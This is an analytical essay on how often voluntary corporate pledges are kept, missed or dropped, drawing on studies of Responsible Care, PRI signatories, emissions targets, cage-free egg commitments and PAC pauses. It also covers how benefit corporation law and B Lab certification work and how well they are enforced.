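Burbano's results probably apply in part to ordinary companies, because they also recruit people who know little about them. But her workers took jobs lasting minutes or days, while permanent employees have years to compare a company's promises with its conduct. Some will object if the two differ, as employees at Google have done. A false pledge may therefore save a company money on hiring but cost it more later.

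A large employer could study pledges under more realistic conditions by asking a randomly chosen half of its plant managers to sign a specific promise about safety. It could then compare injuries over the next two years at plants whose managers were asked to sign and at the other plants. This would test whether any effect of the promise lasts, even when managers are under pressure to meet financial targets. It would not show what directors do when keeping a pledge would cost shareholders money.

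## How often other voluntary pledges were kept, missed or dropped

There is no way to count how many signatories kept to the Roundtable's statement. Some other pledges can be checked, either because the company promised a result by a certain date or because researchers can compare members of a scheme with similar firms that stayed out. The reported outcomes vary widely. In one scheme, chemical companies polluted more than comparable firms outside it, while campaigners report that food companies have kept 92% of the egg pledges that have come due. The difference is partly real and partly a result of how people counted.

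### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes listed over 100 management practices but did not say how much pollution a company had to cut. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production process or using less office paper. Members graded their own progress each year, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

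King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cut toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

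When the programme began, members were dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, as King and Lenox had predicted. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found a similar pattern among the Roundtable's signatories.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. That result disappeared in a stricter test, which could use only firms that joined or left the programme after 1990. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying membership made companies worse, but more confident that it did not make them better. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

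Weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member of Responsible Care could truthfully have advertised a large improvement. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up, possibly because the programme led campaigners to concentrate on them. If so, Responsible Care did reduce pollution, but it did so among non-members, which makes the programme look like a failure when members are compared with them.

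A later study with more data, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), had a less favourable result. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that participation in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference amounts to roughly four years of progress. To separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't, the study relied partly on whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. This works only if earlier membership was connected with later pollution solely through joining the programme, which is debatable because the association had long attracted a particular kind of firm.

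The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that participation prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

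These results are compatible if accidents harm companies more than routine emissions do. An explosion destroys equipment, stops production and may kill employees, so a company has its own reasons to follow good advice on preventing one. It bears much less of the harm from legal emissions that drift over a neighbouring town. The programme may have helped companies do what was already in their interest without making them do anything more.

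### What changed when outside auditors arrived

King and Lenox suspected that Responsible Care fell short because it lacked punishment by informed outsiders. They contrasted it with the nuclear industry's safety association, which had twice passed its own assessments of a member to the federal regulator. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The chemical industry did tighten its programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005, every member had to have independent auditors certify its management systems. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his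 work with Lenox had helped the programme "achieve its promise".

Two studies of the third-party certification audits found no statistically significant effect on emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants with those from other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) applied difference-in-differences to accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

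The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified a company's procedures for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether its emissions had fallen. A company with good procedures could pass while still polluting heavily, as the theory of decoupling would predict. Auditing emissions might have worked better, but these two studies cannot show that.

### Fund managers and the Principles for Responsible Investment

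Investment firms have been able to sign the United Nations-backed Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) since 2006. Signatories promise to consider environmental, social and governance issues when choosing investments, and to press the companies they own to do better on these issues. By 2020, signatories managed more than $120 trillion. To join, a senior executive signs, and the firm pays a small annual fee and reports on its own activities. The PRI had no minimum requirements until 2018 and did not remove any signatory for failing them until September 2020.

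In *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, Kim and Yoon (2021) compared 448 actively managed US mutual funds, belonging to 86 firms that signed, in the six quarters after signing with the quarters before. Inflows soon rose by 4.9% of a fund's assets per quarter, which compounds over six quarters to a fund about a third larger than it would otherwise have been. Kim and Yoon concede that they cannot isolate the cause very well, since a firm may sign just as it begins a marketing campaign.

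The funds' holdings barely changed. The average score of a fund's shares, as rated from 0 to 10 by the data company MSCI, changed by −0.04 after signing, with a 95% range of about −0.10 to +0.02 (calculated from the published t-statistic). Scores typically differ between funds by about 0.7, so this study could have detected a fairly small improvement, unlike the comparison of violations among Roundtable signatories. Scores from two other rating companies showed the same result. Kim and Yoon also checked whether the funds sold badly rated shares, whether the companies they held improved, and how the funds voted, and found no meaningful follow-through.

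Ratings are an unreliable measure, though. MSCI's scores for these funds had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of Sustainalytics, another large provider, so a fund manager who sincerely tried to buy responsible companies might not improve on either scale. Managers may also have put pressure on companies in private meetings that aren't recorded in any database. Kim and Yoon acknowledge in the published version, *Analyzing Active Fund Managers’ Commitment to ESG* (2023), that they may have missed such efforts, but say a reasonable reader could see the results as consistent with greenwashing.

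The researchers also found that the funds that signed had been no better than other funds beforehand, so a saver who picked a fund for its PRI logo would have learned almost nothing about what the fund owned.

The same pledge was more informative outside the United States. *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Krüger, Gibson Brandon and colleagues, 2022) found that signatories there held better-rated portfolios than non-signatories, while US signatories' portfolios were rated no better than those of non-signatories. The US signatories with the worst ratings had recently underperformed, sold to the general public or joined late. That pattern fits the theory that social pressure makes a pledge less informative. It is less clear whether signing changed portfolios outside the United States, because investors who already held better-rated portfolios may have been the ones who signed.

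### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

Pledges with a deadline are easier to check. In a study published in *Nature Climate Change* in January 2025, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies that had promised to reduce their emissions by 2020. They found that 88 companies missed their targets and another 320 stopped reporting on theirs. The other 633, about 60%, met their targets. The evidence came mainly from the companies' own disclosures.

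Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair, Finland's national airline, had a target for 2020 but did not mention it in that year's financial statements. The airline instead had two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Whether one counts such cases has a large effect on the result. Suppose companies make 100 pledges, of which they keep 60, miss 10 and drop 30. Someone who divides by all the pledges gets

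60 / 100 = 60%

Someone who divides only by the pledges with a reported outcome gets

60 / (60 + 10) = 86%

About 61% of the real targets were met if dropped pledges are counted in the total, and about 88% if they are left out. Both figures are correct, but the higher one only measures how often companies succeeded when they were still willing to publish the result. Applying it to all pledges assumes that the dropped ones would have turned out like the rest, which is implausible because a company on course to meet a target has little reason to stop mentioning it. The lower figure is the better guide for anybody deciding whether to rely on a new pledge, because nobody knows at that point which pledges will be dropped.

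Even the lower figure may overstate what the companies themselves achieved. Lockdowns cut travel and production in 2020, the year the targets were due, so some companies may have met theirs because of the pandemic. Others would have met theirs anyway because their electricity suppliers burned less coal.

Jiang and her colleagues also found that companies received more favourable press coverage and higher environmental ratings when they first announced the targets. When companies missed them, their coverage, ratings and share prices did not change significantly. NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* concludes that the present system rewards ambition more than action. In terms of the keep-or-break condition, companies benefited when they announced a target and had almost nothing to lose by missing it later. Many of the 633 companies therefore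 quite likely kept their targets because doing so cost them little.

### Cage-free eggs

Food companies' promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens have the best published record. Sarfas reports in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89% the year before. The figure comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal protection groups that campaigns for these pledges and tracks them. The count covers 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*.

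Campaigners have reasons to overstate or understate the share of pledges that were kept. A high rate shows donors and other companies that the campaign works, while a low one puts pressure on the companies that are late. The groups also depend heavily on what companies tell them, because they cannot inspect every supplier. Still, a company that falsely claimed to have kept its pledge would be lying about a definite fact to people who are motivated to catch it.

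The 92% is sensitive to several choices besides the treatment of dropped pledges.

The share of pledges kept depends partly on whether pledges not yet due are counted. Open Wing Alliance (2023) reported that companies had fulfilled 89% of the pledges due by 2022. It also reported that 1,157 of the almost 2,500 companies that had ever made a pledge had fulfilled it, or about 46%. Counting the rest as failures would be unfair, since many still had years to go, but 46% is the right figure for measuring how much of the promised change had happened.

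The 92% includes companies that fulfilled their pledges late. A company that finishes two years late has still changed what it buys, but the figure should not be read as the share of companies that finished on time. In a discussion of the previous report, *89% of cage-free egg commitments with deadlines of 2023*, a member of the tracking team said the cumulative rate for 2023 had since risen from 89% to 93%.

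Counting companies also gives a small café chain the same weight as a large supermarket chain. A commenter on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* (2025) asked the campaigners to count hens or eggs instead. Suppose nine companies that each buy a million eggs a year keep their pledges, and a tenth company that buys 91 million does not. Then 90% of the companies have kept their pledges, but only 9% of the eggs are cage-free.

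The count also omits companies whose pledges were due in 2025, including some of the largest. The Humane League (2026), an animal protection group, says hundreds of companies had set that deadline. Kroger, one of the biggest US grocery chains, missed it, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* (2026). Ohlemeier (2026), in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, names Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods as manufacturers that fell short. But most companies with global pledges had reached their 2025 goals, according to The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* (2025). Still, if 500 more pledges came due and companies kept 60% of them (both figures are invented), the overall rate would drop from 92% to about 82%.

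### The same pledge in two regions

Ten international companies promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 but had not confirmed doing so in Asia by November 2026. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from animal advocates, compares the companies' own figures.

| Company | United States or the West | Asia |
|---|---|---|
| IHG (hotels meeting the commitment, 2025) | 99.2% in the US | 0% in Greater China |
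| Marriott (share of egg spending at managed hotels, 2025) | 90.8% in the US | 59.1% in Greater China |
| Unilever (share of eggs) | 100% in Europe and North America | 7% in Asia and Oceania, 2023 |

Unilever has since said it will end its commitment to reach 100% cage-free eggs globally, fifteen months after the Open Wing Alliance praised its progress. Under a new policy from September 2026, Kraft Heinz promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. Sodexo has given itself until as late as 2035 in countries where supply is still developing. Radisson says it will not set further dated targets where it sees no credible way to meet them.

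These changes also complicate any tally of kept and missed pledges. If a tracker uses Sodexo's new date, the pledge is left out of the calculation for up to nine years because it is not yet due. Using Kraft Heinz's narrower wording could turn a missed global pledge into a kept regional one. To avoid these problems, trackers have to score each pledge against the company's original wording and deadline.

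Where cage-free eggs are scarce, some companies can meet a global pledge by buying credits, which pay a farmer to produce cage-free eggs that are sold elsewhere. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) celebrated Lagardère Travel Retail for reaching 100% cage-free in every market, although only 62% of its egg supply in Asia was physically cage-free. Hens may benefit equally from credits, but the company's customers in Asia could still be eating eggs from caged hens.

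### Donations after 6 January 2021

On 6 January 2021 a crowd attacked the US Capitol as Congress met to certify the presidential election. That night 147 Republican members voted to reject some of the results. Within days, dozens of large companies said they would stop or suspend donations from their political action committees, the funds through which their employees and executives give to candidates.

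Outsiders can check these promises more easily than almost any other, because the committees must report their donations to candidates to the Federal Election Commission. But their wording makes them hard to score. Microsoft said it would give nothing to the objectors for the whole 2022 election cycle, which anyone could check, but Marriott announced a "pause" in giving to them with no end date. Other companies suspended donations to both parties while they reviewed their policies.

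Some companies were giving to objectors again before the end of 2021. A company that had promised only a pause could say it had kept its word, but customers who had understood the announcement as a lasting refusal would disagree, so a count of kept pledges would depend on which reading the researcher chose. A company could also keep the literal terms of its pledge while giving to a party committee or trade association that supported the same politicians. The best measure of these pledges is therefore how much money objectors received, directly and indirectly, compared with similar politicians over the same period.

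### Which features go with keeping a pledge

Set side by side, these cases differ in several ways at once.

| Pledge | What it specifies | Deadline | Who checks | Organised pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Management practices | None | Members; auditors from 2005 | Mostly on the industry as a whole | Pollution no better than outsiders'; fewer accidents in one study |
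| PRI | Broad principles | None | Members' own reports | From some large clients | No clear change at US funds |
| Emissions targets | A quantity | 2020 | Mostly companies' own reports | Little once the deadline passed | About 60% kept, 31% dropped |
| Cage-free eggs | All eggs | Mostly 2025 or earlier | Campaign groups | Strong, aimed at named companies | 92% of those due by 2024 kept |
| Donation pauses | Which politicians get no money | Often none | Anyone, from public records | Strong at first | Some companies soon resumed |

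Cost is harder to put in a table because it varies so much within each row. Signing the PRI costs a fund manager almost nothing, but carrying it out could mean giving up profitable shares. Cage-free eggs cost more than ordinary ones, but eggs are a small part of what a hotel spends. An emissions target may require a new factory or just a new electricity contract.

Pledges with a number and a date had a better record on this list than vague ones, and the pledge with the most persistent campaigners had the best. Because companies choose what to promise, this doesn't show that specific wording or pressure from activists makes them keep their word. A firm that expects its emissions to fall by 20% anyway can safely publish that figure as a target, while one that faces an expensive change will prefer to speak of its values. Specific pledges would then have a better record even if their wording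 influenced no one.

Campaigners also choose which pledges to seek. Animal advocates picked a demand that large companies could afford and that a growing number of suppliers could meet. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* (2026), a review of evidence on corporate campaigns, notes that several US states and the European Union have laws on cages, so some companies had to change their suppliers regardless of what they had promised. By August 2025, 45.7% of US laying hens were cage-free. The pledges, the laws and the campaigns behind both probably all contributed, but a fulfilment rate cannot show how much each did.

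The honesty-oath experiments suggest that specific wording does have some effect of its own, at least on individuals over a few minutes.

IHG had one worldwide cage-free egg pledge with one deadline, yet almost all of its US hotels complied and none of those in Greater China did. Neither the pledge's wording nor the sincerity of IHG's management can explain this difference. The two markets differed in the local supply of cage-free eggs, their price, the law and the number of people likely to complain. The figures do not show which of these mattered most, but together they were enough to produce nearly full compliance in one market and none in the other.

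Responsible Care comes closest to a test of monitoring, because auditing began while the programme was already running. It made no detectable difference. The donation pledges also suggest that making a pledge easy to check is not enough to ensure that companies keep it, because audits that don't cover emissions don't make a rise in pollution more likely to be noticed, and a public database carries no penalty. The missed emissions targets show this too, since the companies that openly failed suffered no measurable loss.

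This makes organised pressure the most plausible reason, apart from the modest cost, that so many egg pledges were kept. Campaigners kept lists, returned to the same companies every year and published the names of those that were late. But they did not choose their targets at random. If they focused on companies that were ready to give in, the rate would have been high even without much pressure. A campaign group could test the effect of pressure by choosing at random which overdue companies to pursue first.

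### Withdrawals when the politics changed

Organised pressure can also push companies to abandon a pledge. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify large companies and other institutions for possible investigation over their diversity programmes. Three days later, the retailer Target announced that it was ending its three-year diversity goals. Keeping such a pledge now carried a legal risk and brought less political reward.

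Other companies faced the same government and decided differently. Costco's board opposed a shareholder proposal to report on the risks of its diversity programmes, and shareholders rejected it that same month, with about 98% of votes cast against it. So the change in politics did not by itself determine what companies did, though we can't estimate how many withdrew from two well-known retailers.

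Climate pledges held up better, at least formally. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025), which tracks targets set by countries, regions and companies, found that the number of net-zero targets grew in 2025 despite the political backlash, and that rollbacks remained uncommon. But in the weeks around the end of 2024, the six biggest US banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to align their lending with net zero, and the alliance shut down in October 2025. A bank can leave an alliance and keep its own target, so not every departure counts as a dropped pledge, but the banks no longer had to report to this outside group.

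The number of targets still in place is also a poor guide to how many companies will keep them. Most net-zero targets are decades from their deadlines, and a company can easily leave one on its website. Companies quietly dropped far more of the emissions targets due in 2020 than they openly missed. Anyone counting only announced rollbacks would have overlooked most of these dropped and missed targets until the deadline. Kraft Heinz and Unilever also rewrote their global egg pledges only when the 2025 deadline was very close or had passed.

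When a company drops a pledge, a worker who took a job because of a diversity target, or a town that expected a factory to cut its emissions, loses the same thing whether the company was insincere from the start or gave up the pledge when the pressure on it changed. A company that drops a pledge under a new government may have meant it when it signed, and its managers may even prefer the old policy.

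## Benefit corporations and certified B Corps

Kraft Heinz could narrow its cage-free egg pledge just by publishing a new policy. A company that has written a purpose into its charter needs a shareholder vote to remove it, and until then its directors have a legal duty to weigh that purpose in their decisions. If this duty makes a purpose pledge more effective, benefit corporations should behave differently from similar companies whose directors have no such duty.

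More than 40 US states offered the benefit corporation form by 2025, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026*. Maryland was first, in 2010. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, counted more than 6,000 public benefit corporations (PBCs) registered in Delaware by the end of 2024. About 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013 are PBCs. New registrations peaked at roughly 700 in 2020 and fell to about 400 by 2023. A few prominent users, including OpenAI, Anthropic and, for a time, xAI, have made the form better known than these numbers would suggest.

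### What Delaware law requires

To become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The benefit can be a good effect, or a reduction in a bad one, on almost anyone except the company's shareholders. The law's examples include artistic, religious and scientific benefits.

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance its stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company materially affects. The law does not set how much weight each should get. If closing a plant would raise profits but ruin a town, a PBC's board may keep the plant open at shareholders' expense, which an ordinary Delaware company's board may not do. The PBC's board may also close the plant after considering the effect on the town.

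Directors of public benefit corporations (PBCs) have strong protection whatever they choose. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (Glover and Korn, 2026), a director has met their duties if the decision was informed, involved no conflict of interest and was not one that every person of sound judgment would reject.

Only shareholders can sue over the duty to balance. Under the Delaware Code's § 367, *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a)* (2023), those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, stock worth at least $2 million if that is less. In a listed company worth $10 billion, 2% is $200 million, so the $2 million rule lowers the threshold a hundredfold. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, mention only the 2% and so overstate the obstacle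 in large listed companies.

Shareholders seem to have little incentive to enforce a benefit corporation's purpose. Benefit corporation laws do not provide for money damages when a company neglects its purpose, so a shareholder who won such a case would mainly make the company spend more on other people. The workers, customers or neighbours who would benefit have no right to sue.

A PBC must send its shareholders a statement on its progress at least every two years. The Delaware Code's § 366, *Periodic statements and third-party certification* (2023), requires the statement to cover the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about the results and an assessment of success. The board chooses the objectives and standards and makes the assessment itself. It doesn't have to publish the statement or hire an outside certifier unless the company's charter or bylaws require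 it.

In 2020 Delaware made it easier to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and to stop being one. Previously, a supermajority of shareholders had to approve either change. Shareholders of an ordinary company that became a PBC also had a special right to have a court value their shares and make the company buy them at that price. Delaware abolished both rules, and a board can now make either change with the approval of a simple majority of the shares. This probably attracts companies that could not have won a supermajority, but it also lets their shareholders drop the purpose with a simple majority.

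### Other states' rules and B Lab's certification

Most other states based their laws on a model that B Lab drafted. Under the model, a company must benefit society and the environment as a whole, not just one cause. Every year it must measure itself against a standard written by an outside organization and publish the result on its website. But the company chooses the standard, and nobody has to audit the report. States differ on who can sue. The Indiana Code's *Benefit enforcement proceeding* (2026) lets the company itself or holders of at least 2% of a class of shares bring a case, while Connecticut sets the threshold at 5%.

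A company can be certified by B Lab without being a benefit corporation. In *Job Quality and Employer Practices* (2025), Congdon, Odumosu and Scott report that only about a third of certified US companies are benefit corporations or have another non-traditional structure, such as employee ownership. To be certified, a company answers a long online questionnaire about its workers, customers, communities, governance and environmental impact, and B Lab verifies some of the answers.

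For years a company needed 80 points out of 200 to be certified as a B Corp, so good environmental practices could make up for poor treatment of staff. In April 2025 B Lab published new standards that replace the total score with minimum requirements in seven areas, including climate, human rights and fair work. This should make the certificate more informative, because a customer who cares about wages will know that every company certified under the new rules met the minimum requirements for fair work.

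B Lab also has a conflict of interest because it charges fees to the companies it evaluates. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) put the annual fee at $500 to more than $50,000, depending on the company's revenue. A lax standard would bring in more fees at first but eventually make the label less valuable to the companies that deserve it.

| | Delaware PBC | Model law in other states | B Lab certificate |
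|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One or more benefits that the company chooses | A positive effect on society and the environment overall | Standards that B Lab sets |
| Reporting | To shareholders, every two years | To the public, every year | To B Lab, when the company certifies or renews |
| Outside check | Optional | None; the company applies an outside standard to itself | B Lab verifies some answers |
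| Who can act on a breach | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million of stock in a listed company | The company or its shareholders, often with a 2% or 5% minimum | B Lab, by withdrawing the certificate |

### The first court ruling on PBC directors

For 13 years, no Delaware court ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors. The first decision, on 29 July 2026, concerned MPower, a PBC that lends to international students (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*).

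In January 2025 MPower was about to fall short of the $17 million in cash that its loan agreements required. Two investment funds, which already held about $109 million of its debt and a quarter of its shares, offered $20 million. In return, they wanted the right to turn their debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price later raised to $2.25. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The deal would lift the funds' stake to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the shares asked for a vote, and the chief executive and a company lawyer had recommended one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote.

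Investors with nearly 30% of the shares sued the three directors. Under the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must try to get shareholders the best price reasonably available. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation cannot have that duty, because the law requires them to balance price against other interests. He then dismissed the case under the law's protection for informed, disinterested directors. The investors had conceded that they could not show gross negligence and that the directors had no conflict of interest.

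The investors' complaint was about money. They faulted the search for other lenders and only later added, in a written argument without supporting facts, that the directors had not balanced anything. Nobody asked Cook to decide whether the deal was good for students. The investors held about 15 times the 2% stake needed to enforce the duty to balance, so that threshold did not keep the students' interests out of the case. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon's argument about incentives would predict this.

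No Delaware court has yet ordered a public benefit corporation to pursue its stated benefit, and no court in any other state seems to have done so.

The decision still gives some protection to directors who believe in their company's purpose. If one bidder offers more money and another promises to keep lending to poor students, a PBC's board can now accept the second offer with less fear of a lawsuit. But the decision also protects a board that considers the students briefly and takes the higher bid. Directors had similar freedom under state laws that allowed them to favour stakeholders in takeovers, and they almost never used it to protect workers.

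Glover and Korn warn against reading too much into the case. Cook ruled before either side had gathered evidence, and the investors had made damaging concessions. He left open whether courts should examine a PBC's sale more closely than an ordinary business decision, and a higher court could disagree with him.

### Reports that few companies published

In July 2014 Murray searched for the reports of every benefit corporation formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. All four states required companies to make these reports public. Of the 123 companies, 23 had closed or merged. Only eight of the remaining 100 had a report. He had expected to find between 30 and 60.

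Twenty-four of the 100 had no website, so he wrote to them. Two replied and admitted they had not produced a report, and 22 did not answer. Leaving out those 22 raises the rate only to 8 in 78, or about 10%. Some may have barely been in business. One manager said her company was still in "pilot mode" without revenue, although the law makes no exception for that.

Later counts were no better. Eric Franklin Amarante found a report on the website of only one of 697 Nevada benefit corporations, according to Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, who add that more recent research put most compliance rates well below 20%. Many companies also neglect more basic paperwork. The Grunin Center found more than 3,000 registered benefit corporations in Colorado, of which about 1,000 were in good standing with the state in April 2026.

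These counts are good evidence about enforcement, but they don't measure conduct, since a small bakery that forgets its annual report may still treat its staff well. A report is easy to write, and anyone can check online whether it is missing. If most companies ignored such a clear rule, the much vaguer duty to benefit society probably put little pressure on them either.

Nobody can repeat Murray's count in Delaware, because a PBC there may keep its statement between itself and its shareholders.

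### What PBC charters promise

Fisch and Davidoff Solomon read the charters of 13 Delaware public benefit corporations, including the three then listed on a stock exchange and others that had raised the most venture capital. They judged most of the purpose clauses too vague to enforce. The insurer Lemonade promised to use technology and social impact "to be the world's most loved insurance company", without specifying by whom. Vital Farms, an egg producer, promised among other things to bring joy to its customers.

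Kickstarter, a website where people fund creative projects, committed itself to "fighting inequality" and gave 5% of its profits to the arts and to that cause. It also opposed its employees' plan to form a union, which the employees approved by 46 votes to 37. Some people would call that opposition a breach of its purpose, while others would say that a union at a small technology company has little to do with inequality. The wording of the commitment doesn't settle the matter, so the board can choose the reading it prefers.

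A vague clause does not prove poor conduct, however. Lemonade gave away about 1% of its revenue in 2019 while losing money. According to a survey that Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite, the largest US companies gave about 1% of their pre-tax profits, which are normally far smaller than revenue.

Only one of the 13 clauses, from MPower's 2014 charter, was considered objectively measurable. It named the company's benefit as lending to students from low-income backgrounds, but set no number of students or share of loans. In the 2026 lawsuit, MPower's having a clearer purpose than its peers made no difference, because the people with the right to enforce it wanted something else.

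Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, examined whether listed PBCs had used their charters to make up for the weakness of the law. He studied all 19 that had been listed by the end of 2023, apart from shell companies that had not yet bought a business.

| Way of protecting the purpose | PBCs using it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Supermajority vote to end PBC status or change the benefit | 4 |
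| Shares with extra votes for some holders, usually founders | 9 |
| At least one of these two | 11 |
| B Lab certificate for the company or a subsidiary | 12 |
| At least one of these three | 16 |

If dropping the public benefit purpose required a two-thirds vote, holders of 34% of the shares could block the change. Fifteen of the 19 companies had no such protection. Thirteen of those 15 required supermajority votes to change other parts of their charters, so they and their lawyers had not overlooked the option. None of the 19 made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit.

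Dammann is more optimistic than these figures might suggest. He found that law firms with more experience of listing PBCs wrote stronger protections, so later charters may improve, and he advises legislators to wait. He also thinks the 16 companies in the last row ease the fear that PBCs adopt the form only for show. (In Dammann's online summary, 16 is the number with a B Lab certificate, which seems to be a slip.)

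That conclusion gives too much weight to shares with extra votes. Founders of ordinary technology companies also use these shares, which protect whatever the founder wants. If the founder loses interest in the public benefit, the extra votes make it harder for other shareholders to insist on it. A B Lab certificate is better evidence of good conduct, but, as Dammann acknowledges, it covers only the period before certification.

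To look for a difference in conduct, Dammann compared the ESG scores of 17 of the PBCs with those of 340 ordinary Delaware companies of similar size that had been listed for equally long. The scores did not differ significantly, which gives no sign of either a selection effect or a pledge effect.

But 17 companies are too few to rule out a moderate difference. If scores typically vary by 15 points from one company to the next (an invented figure), the gap would have to be about 7 points to be statistically significant. The scores also reward disclosure, not just conduct, as the studies of Roundtable signatories showed.

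### Why investors fund PBCs

In *The Future or Fancy* (2021), Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon identified 295 Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs) that had raised early-stage money between 2013 and 2019. They raised more than $2.5 billion in all, much of it from ordinary venture capital firms, even though a PBC's directors may give away some of its investors' returns. PBCs raised slightly less per funding round than other start-ups, and those that sold to consumers raised more on average than other PBCs.

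The second pattern could mean that investors value the form as advertising, and Dorff and colleagues worry about "purpose washing". They also acknowledge other explanations. Consumer companies may need more money, for example to pay for marketing. Because the study covers only PBCs that found investors, it cannot show whether the form helped or hindered them.

Chen and Mezzanotti's data included start-ups that raised nothing, so they could compare how often public benefit corporations (PBCs) and other start-ups raised venture capital. Of the PBCs founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other Delaware start-ups.

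The form itself did not double a start-up's chances, though. When the two researchers left out companies that had switched to or from PBC status and compared start-ups founded in the same year, the gap fell from 5.6 percentage points to 2.9, probably in part because many companies became PBCs after finding investors. Among companies that converted and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted after the first investment, often around the time of a funding round.

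The remaining gap seems to come largely from investors who want to support a social purpose. Venture capital firms put more money into PBCs after raising a fund with social aims. When states barred their public pension funds from considering anything but financial returns, investment in local PBCs and the number of new ones both fell. This suggests that PBCs were not attracting investment simply because they were better businesses.

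This is a selection effect. The form helps founders and investors with similar aims find each other. It may also encourage some founders to adopt a purpose because money is available for it, and those founders have less reason to keep the purpose once the money is gone. PBCs did at least as well as other start-ups in raising funding and in later being sold or listed on the stock market, but the study does not measure how the companies treated anyone. Chen and Mezzanotti write that nothing guarantees a PBC will operate differently in practice.

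Venture capital firms can usually veto a change of legal form. If they let a company become a PBC after investing in it, they either shared its purpose or did not expect the purpose to cost them much.

### Whether certified companies treat workers better

A report by Congdon, Odumosu and Scott for WorkRise, a project of the Urban Institute, draws on unusually detailed information about working conditions at certified companies. It uses questionnaires from all 1,746 US companies with at least one employee that held B Lab certification in May 2024. B Lab paid for the report and supplied the data, though the institute says its funders do not determine its findings.

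Nearly three-quarters of these companies had fewer than 50 employees, so the results are weak evidence about companies as large as those that signed the Roundtable's statement. About 36% reported that more than 90% of their employees were satisfied. But 26% did not regularly measure satisfaction, which is surprising for companies that advertise their care for workers.

Congdon and colleagues set out to compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones on pay, benefits, training and employees' say in decisions. Such a comparison can help job seekers find a good employer, but it is a poor test of whether certification improves jobs, because B Lab awarded points for many of the same practices. Certified companies would look better even if none had changed anything to get the certificate.

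Seeking certification could also change companies before they receive it. A company might score 70 points on its first attempt at the questionnaire, then introduce paid parental leave to reach 80 and qualify. A study that begins when B Lab issues the certificate would miss that improvement. To measure it, researchers would need to follow companies from their first attempt and compare them with similar companies that never tried.

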